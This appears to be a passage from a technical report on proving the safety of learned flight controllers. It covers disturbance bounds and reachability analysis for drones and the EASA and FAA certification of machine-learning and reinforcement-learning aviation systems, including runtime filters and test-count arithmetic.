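Even when a normal distribution is predicted perfectly, 0.27% of readings fall outside three standard deviations. At 50 readings a second, that is about one every seven seconds on each axis. A single such reading does little harm, because an extra 1 m/s² lasting a fiftieth of a second changes the drone's speed by only 2 cm/s. A gust that stays outside the bounds for half a second is far more dangerous, but a distribution of individual readings does not show how long gusts last.

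When new measurements fall outside the bounds, the program adds them to its data and updates the regression. The regression also takes recent disturbances as inputs, so its prediction can change before the update. Suppose instead that the upper bound were simply the mean of the last 25 readings plus three standard deviations. In calm air, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the bound would be 0.3 m/s². After three readings of a 1 m/s² gust, which take 0.06 seconds, it would rise to 1.14 m/s² and cover the gust. A regression trained mostly on calm flight might respond more slowly, because its training data contain few examples of a gust building up.

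A quick correction to the bound still leaves the drone in a passage that is too narrow. With a bound of 1.14 m/s² and a one-second look-ahead, the drone needs a passage 1.24 m wide, but this one is 0.7 m wide. The check now rejects every command the network proposes, so the LQR has to bring the drone out alone. The claim that the drone can always return to safety relied on the old bound, so it no longer holds in this passage.

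The canyon flights hardly tested this problem. The disturbances grew gradually as the canyon narrowed, and the drone took at least 100 seconds to cover the half-metre that the team used to calculate its percentages. A model that predicts the near future from the recent past is well suited to such slow changes.

### An earlier quadcopter that checked its own model

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) had already combined a learned disturbance model with reachability analysis on a real quadcopter. The system also checked whether the model still matched the measurements and switched to a safe policy when it did not.

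They used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which resembles the reach-avoid recursion but assumes the worst disturbance at every moment instead of averaging over all disturbances. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain it as a game in which one player steers the vehicle away from danger and the other towards it. The value of a state is the vehicle's smallest distance from danger over time if both players do their best. States with a value of zero or more form the safe set.

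Suppose a drone is falling at 2 m/s and its motors can slow it at 5 m/s² in still air. If an unknown disturbance can reduce that deceleration by up to 1.5 m/s², the drone needs 0.57 m to stop, so at that speed any height below 0.57 m is outside the safe set. If the drone learns that the disturbance is at most 0.5 m/s², it needs only 0.44 m.

Fisac and colleagues modelled altitude and vertical speed, and required the drone to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A reinforcement learning program could try any command inside the safe set, but the safe policy took over at the edge. In the first test, the program started untrained and let the drone fall. The safe policy applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. The safe policy then intervened so often that the program learned little at first, but after about a minute the drone was roughly following its planned path.

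In the second test, the drone began with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s² and then learned a new one using a Gaussian process. This statistical method predicts the disturbance in each state from measurements in similar states and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The new bound was the 95% interval at each state separately, so the chance that it held in every state at once could be much lower than 95%.

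The first learned bound used only 10 seconds of data and was too narrow. The drone detected this because the measured disturbances kept coming close to the bound. Each new measurement updated the estimated probability that the disturbance at the current state was within the bound. When this probability fell below a threshold, the safe policy took over and kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the program calculated a wider bound, and the resulting safe set was between the first two in size.

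The third test most resembled a gust. Fisac and colleagues used a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which they considered ample, and switched on a fan that blew most strongly near the ground. The drone hit the ground several times without the monitoring, but when the monitoring was on, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected air. A cautious bound chosen in advance can be wrong too, and the monitoring helped even though the drone was not learning new bounds. But the fan's effect increased as the drone descended, which gave some warning. A gust that arrives at full strength would leave much less time to retreat.

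### What zonotopes gain and give up

Hamilton-Jacobi methods work with nonlinear models and sets of any shape, but they usually need a grid. With two state variables, the quadcopter could recalculate its disturbance model and safe set in about two seconds. With 100 grid points per variable, the canyon drone's four extra variables would multiply the work by 10^8, increasing the time from two seconds to more than six years. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some models into smaller parts, including quadcopter models with six and ten variables, but the model must have a suitable structure.

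Zonotopes make the calculation fast enough to repeat in flight, but the model must be linear and the look-ahead limited. The canyon check covers a fixed number of steps and relies on the return test for anything later, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi safe set covers all future time as long as the bound is correct.

The canyon drone could use the earlier system's monitoring without its grid. It already measures the disturbance at every step, so comparing each measurement with the bounds would take almost no extra computing. Responding to an alarm would be harder, since the drone may already be in a passage that wider bounds would have ruled out. One option is to let it enter a narrow passage only if it could still get out under the original, wider bounds, though this would give up some of the freedom gained from the tighter ones.

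Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, make the learned set more reliable. They start with a cautious set of possible disturbances and use a linear program to find the smallest scaled copy that covers their estimates of past disturbances, including the uncertainty in those estimates. The copy always stays inside the original set. The resulting reachable sets contain the true state with a stated high probability, which the canyon method does not guarantee. So far, the evidence comes from numerical examples with linear systems. The guarantee also depends on the original set being wide enough, and in the fan test, a range that the engineers considered ample was too narrow.

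## What certification would require of a learned trajectory system

The canyon drone flew in a laboratory, and the X-62A flew over a test range with a safety pilot on board. Before a manufacturer can sell a learned system for ordinary flights, it must convince a regulator that the system is safe enough.

Certification starts with engineers listing the ways each function of the aircraft could fail. They judge the worst effect of each failure and use it to set a target failure rate. The second column below gives the usual targets for large aeroplanes, and the last column gives the failure-free flying time needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a system meets its target.

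| Worst effect of the failure | Target rate per flight hour | Development assurance level | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 10^-7 | B | 30 million |
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 10^-5 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D | 3,000 |

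The required number of hours is 3 divided by the target rate, the same rule used for simulated flights. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Simulation is faster. With 10,000 processors, each running 100 times faster than real time, 3 billion simulated hours would take about four months. But if the simulator leaves out a hazard that destroys an aircraft once in ten million hours, the real failure rate would be 100 times the target, and no amount of simulated flying would reveal the hazard.

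Hardware engineers avoid this problem by combining parts. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This doesn't work for two copies of the same software, because an error in one is also in the other. Software developers therefore follow a development process instead of trying to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing. The strictness of the process depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A for the most critical functions to D for minor ones.

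### From a requirement to a line of code

That process relies on traceability. Suppose a requirement forbids advice to descend when the aircraft is less than 1,000 ft above the ground. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the height with 1,000 ft, and a reviewer can point to that line and to the tests on either side of the limit. Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, because code that no test reaches may do something that no requirement calls for.

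Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why neither tracing requirements nor measuring test coverage works for a neural network. No individual weight corresponds to the 1,000 ft rule, so a reviewer can't trace the rule to a specific part of the network. Every input also passes through the whole network, so a single test can produce 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

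Reinforcement learning (RL) also provides no table of correct answers to check a policy against. The ACAS Xu networks learned from such a table, which gave the right scores for every grid point, so engineers could count the errors. In RL, the designers write a reward instead, and the policy's choices determine which situations it encounters in training. Changing the reward therefore changes the training data too.

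EASA's main response is learning assurance, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the trained model performs well enough on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe some of the objectives in EASA's guidance. Developers must show that their data represent the intended conditions, test the trained model on independent data, set a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on new inputs, and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer doesn't change its behaviour.

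The operational design domain partly replaces traceability. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest guidance, the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace a network's output to a rule can still show that it occurred under conditions the developer had declared and tested. This evidence is weaker because a network may behave badly at an untested point well inside its domain, as the ACAS Xu networks did, whereas a conventional program can be traced even in a case nobody tested.

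### Rules still in draft

EASA has published guidance on machine learning since 2021, but none of it is binding. EASA describes Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, as a first set of objectives that applicants can use until formal rules exist. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person oversees them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, at first, EASA will accept only offline supervised learning and will not accept any learned component at Level A or B.

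The binding rules will come from rulemaking task RMT.0742, which EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* links to the EU's AI Act. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

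EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This issue is the first to cover reinforcement learning, and it also covers Level 3, advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. The essay on its opening chapters describes a Level 3A, in which a person steps in only when alerted, and a Level 3B, with no person involved. It also describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

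The industry standard is narrower. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is drafting it with SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to supervised models that do not change in service, and to Level C or below. Reinforcement learning is left to the second issue. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, when the target date was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. A separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027, and rules that a manufacturer could follow would come after that.

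None of the learned systems described so far would fall within the scope of this first issue. The F-16 agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and the Citation and canyon controllers also kept learning in flight. The ACAS Xu networks were trained offline with supervised learning, but collision avoidance would probably need a level above C.

The FAA has started from individual projects instead. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and early approvals will go only to learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a test case from Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker that employs one of them. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a program that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only Level D.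 Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. This is a precedent, although for a function whose failure has minor effects.

The FAA also worries that the draft standard focuses too much on how a model was developed and too little on the model installed on the aircraft. It wants measurements of the finished model, including its precision, its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how well the data cover its domain. A frozen RL policy could meet some of these demands, since engineers can measure its sensitivity like that of any other network. Precision is harder to measure because the FAA defines it as agreement with the expected output in the data, and an RL policy has no expected output for most states.

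### Arguing that a learned policy is safe

Several groups have proposed ways to fill the gap. Researchers at TU Delft, for example, drafted certification guidelines for RL models in air transport because EASA's guidance at the time covered only supervised learning.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing method for building assurance arguments about machine learning. An assurance argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each can rest on a piece of evidence. The paper's running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. An argument for such a vehicle might depend on four claims:

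- The safety requirements cover every way in which the vehicle could hit something.
- The simulator reproduces the vehicle's braking and sensor errors closely enough.
- The trained policy meets the requirements in situations that played no part in its training.
- The policy behaves in the same way on the vehicle's own computer.

If tests show that the vehicle brakes too late near corners, the developers may change the reward and retrain the policy. The new policy can differ from the old one everywhere, so the earlier tests no longer support the third claim. AMLAS-RL suits this problem because it builds the argument iteratively. The wheeled-vehicle example shows how to construct an argument, but not that a regulator would accept one for an aircraft, where the third claim would need far more evidence.

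An argument can also leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers had already applied to the planned neural-network flight test with a geofence, searches for such omissions, and RL-STPA adapts it to reinforcement learning. The analyst takes each command that a controller can give and asks how it could cause harm. For a planner that advises a crew on how to avoid storms, the questions would produce a table like this:

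| How the advice could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The planner stays silent because it has received no new forecast |
| Given when harmful | The planner recommends a gap that is about to close |
| Too early or too late | The planner recommends a turn after the aircraft has passed the last safe turning point |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The planner keeps showing an old detour after the storm has moved across it |

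Only the second row describes a bad route. A reward that scores each route for delay and storm risk would not cover the first row, and would cover the remaining rows only if the simulator included late messages and old displays.

### What an advisory storm planner would need

Hentzen and colleagues' storm planner was too slow to use in flight. A network trained by reinforcement learning could make a recommendation in a fraction of a second. Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify such a network to advise airliner crews, who may accept or ignore its recommendations.

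EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests opening such a discussion with the system's purpose, including what it should not be used for. This planner recommends a route around forecast storms during cruise. It doesn't steer the aircraft, separate it from other traffic or replace the weather radar. The evidence at this stage is a hazard assessment. A complete failure of the planner is probably minor, because the crew can plan the detour by hand. A convincing but wrong recommendation is worse, and the assessment might rate it as major. If the assessment rated it as hazardous, the planner would need Level B and could not use the first issue of ED-324.

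The target for a major failure is 10^-5 per flight hour. Suppose crews use the planner for 2% of their flying time and receive a new recommendation every ten minutes, or an average of 0.12 recommendations per flight hour. If the crew rejects 90% of the dangerous ones, at most about one recommendation in 1,200 can be dangerous. Assuming the crew rejects 99% loosens this requirement on the network tenfold, to about one in 120.

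The manufacturer would next have to define the operational design domain, which would list ranges for altitude, airspeed and wind, the number and size of the storms, the season and region, the age of the forecast and how far ahead the planner looks. The manufacturer could derive these ranges with the method of Werner and colleagues. For a planner built only on Hentzen and colleagues' forecasts, the domain would have to be limited to winter storms over Spain, up to 40 minutes ahead. The manufacturer needs data showing that its training and test cases cover the declared ranges and combinations of them. Six variables divided into five bands each give 15,625 combinations, so 10,000 test flights could not cover each combination even once. The manufacturer must also show that the planner detects when it has left the domain and withdraws its advice.

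The reward and the simulator need separate evidence. As in the earlier choice between two routes, penalizing storm encounters doesn't cap the risk. The manufacturer should therefore state the safety limit as its own requirement and test the policy against it, rather than present a high reward as proof of safety.

To validate the simulator, the manufacturer would compare it with storms from days not used to build it. Of the places where the simulator gives a 10% chance of a storm, about one in ten should have one. The manufacturer would also have to look for rules that the simulator lacks, like the structural limits missing from the first air-combat simulations.

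*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about an agent that advises a controller, shows what some of this documentation might contain. The agent trains in simulated airspace modelled on a London control centre, with trajectory predictions informed by more than 20 million flights. The case lists the agent's inputs and permitted commands. It also lists separate reward terms for staying on route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands, so a reviewer can ask why each term has its weight. Even with this much flight data, the simulator may be unrealistic in a rare emergency.

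After training, the manufacturer freezes the policy and tests it. To show that the rate of dangerous recommendations is below one in 1,200, it must test the policy in 3,600 independent storm situations without getting a dangerous recommendation. If it can rely on crews to reject 99% of dangerous recommendations, 360 situations are enough. Storms on the same afternoon share the same weather, so one region may not have 3,600 independent situations in a year, and the tests would need many years of records.

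The kind of numerical bound matters as well. A common general-purpose formula, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the gap between a frozen policy's true failure rate and its rate in n tests. At 95% confidence the gap is at most

√(ln 20 / (2n)).

With 3,600 tests, this bound is about 2%, or one in 49, even if the policy never fails. For the same data, the exact calculation for zero failures gives one in 1,200. A manufacturer could therefore meet a requirement for "a bound" with a figure 24 times too weak for its own safety target.

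Other tests would check whether a small error in the aircraft's position reverses the recommendation, and whether the flight computer gives the same results as the computer used for training. If the planner switches between left and right detours whenever a storm moves by a hundred metres, a crew could lose time even though each route is safe.

The assumption that crews reject 90% of dangerous recommendations also needs evidence. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that putting a person in charge is not enough. The manufacturer could test crews in a flight simulator by giving them some deliberately wrong recommendations. If crews rejected all of 29 wrong recommendations, the true rejection rate would be above 90%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate above 99% at the same confidence would take 299 rejections without a miss. Pilots who know they are in a test will probably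 look harder for mistakes than pilots at the end of a long night flight, so the sessions would have to hide the errors among many good recommendations. The display should also show the forecast behind each route, because a crew can't judge a route from a line on a map alone.

Once the planner is in service, the airline should record each forecast and recommendation, the crew's decision and where the storms went. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect 72,000 recommendations a year, 20 times as many as the test, though aircraft near the same storm would supply much of the same information. The records might show that encounters are becoming more common because the weather service has changed its forecasts, even though the network is the same. The essay on Issue 03 mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs without influencing the flight. An airline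 could use these to collect records before any crew sees the advice.

A retrained network is a new policy, so the manufacturer has to repeat the tests on fresh storm situations. A change of flight computer requires less, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an analysis of which earlier evidence is still valid.

### Can a certified filter replace this evidence?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a simple, certified filter could catch every dangerous command. The learned part could then stay as opaque as the F-16 agents. Suppose the learned part issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check with about 3,000 hours of testing. If the filter misses one in a million of these commands, dangerous commands get through at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the target for catastrophic failures.

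Conventional practice offers some support. If two independent parts must both fail before a catastrophe can happen, developers may build one to Level A and the other to Level C. A learned controller behind a Level A filter could then stay under the ceiling in ED-324's first issue, if it was trained by supervised learning. EASA is also considering runtime monitors as a way to comply with its objectives. The essay finds "delegated oversight" in Issue 03, in which an independent system replaces a human monitor. This arrangement also resembles a filter.

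Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither EASA nor the FAA reduces the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. Collins got no such reduction for its altitude adviser. A component with an independent filter might still qualify for a lower level, but the manufacturer would have to prove the filter's independence.

The filter also has to cover every hazard. In the example above, suppose the filter doesn't check for 1% of the dangerous commands, such as routes that use too much fuel. The combined rate is then at least 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times the target, even if the filter catches all the rest. Altitude floors and load limits, both of which the X-62A filter enforced, are easy to state as boundaries, but hazards that depend on the purpose of the flight are much harder.

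The calculation also assumes that the learned part rarely needs the filter. An agent trained with a filter in its simulator may learn to fly right at the limit, because the filter prevents the crashes that would have taught it to stay away. If it reaches the limit once an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours, the filter has to be 1,000 times more reliable.

Needless interventions can themselves cause accidents. Suppose a filter wrongly takes over once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these takeovers happens where a sudden turn would be fatal, for example close to another aircraft. These takeovers alone would cause a catastrophe once in ten million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. The near collisions that ACAS X caused in simulation are an example of this effect. A more sensitive filter misses fewer dangers but intervenes needlessly more often, so its designers have to measure both.

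Some learned components are easier to protect than an RL policy for a new task. The Safety Net of Christensen and colleagues corrects a network using a table of its known mistakes. This works because a complete reference table already exists for that network, whereas a new RL task has none.

A filter for the storm planner might reject any recommended route with more than a 1% chance of meeting a storm. If it calculated that chance from the same forecast as the planner, a wrong forecast would make both fail. If a tenth of the dangerous recommendations came from bad forecasts, the filter could stop at most nine in ten of them. A filter that used the aircraft's own weather radar would be more independent, but radar shows current rain rather than where the storms will be in half an hour, which is what the planner's advice is based on.
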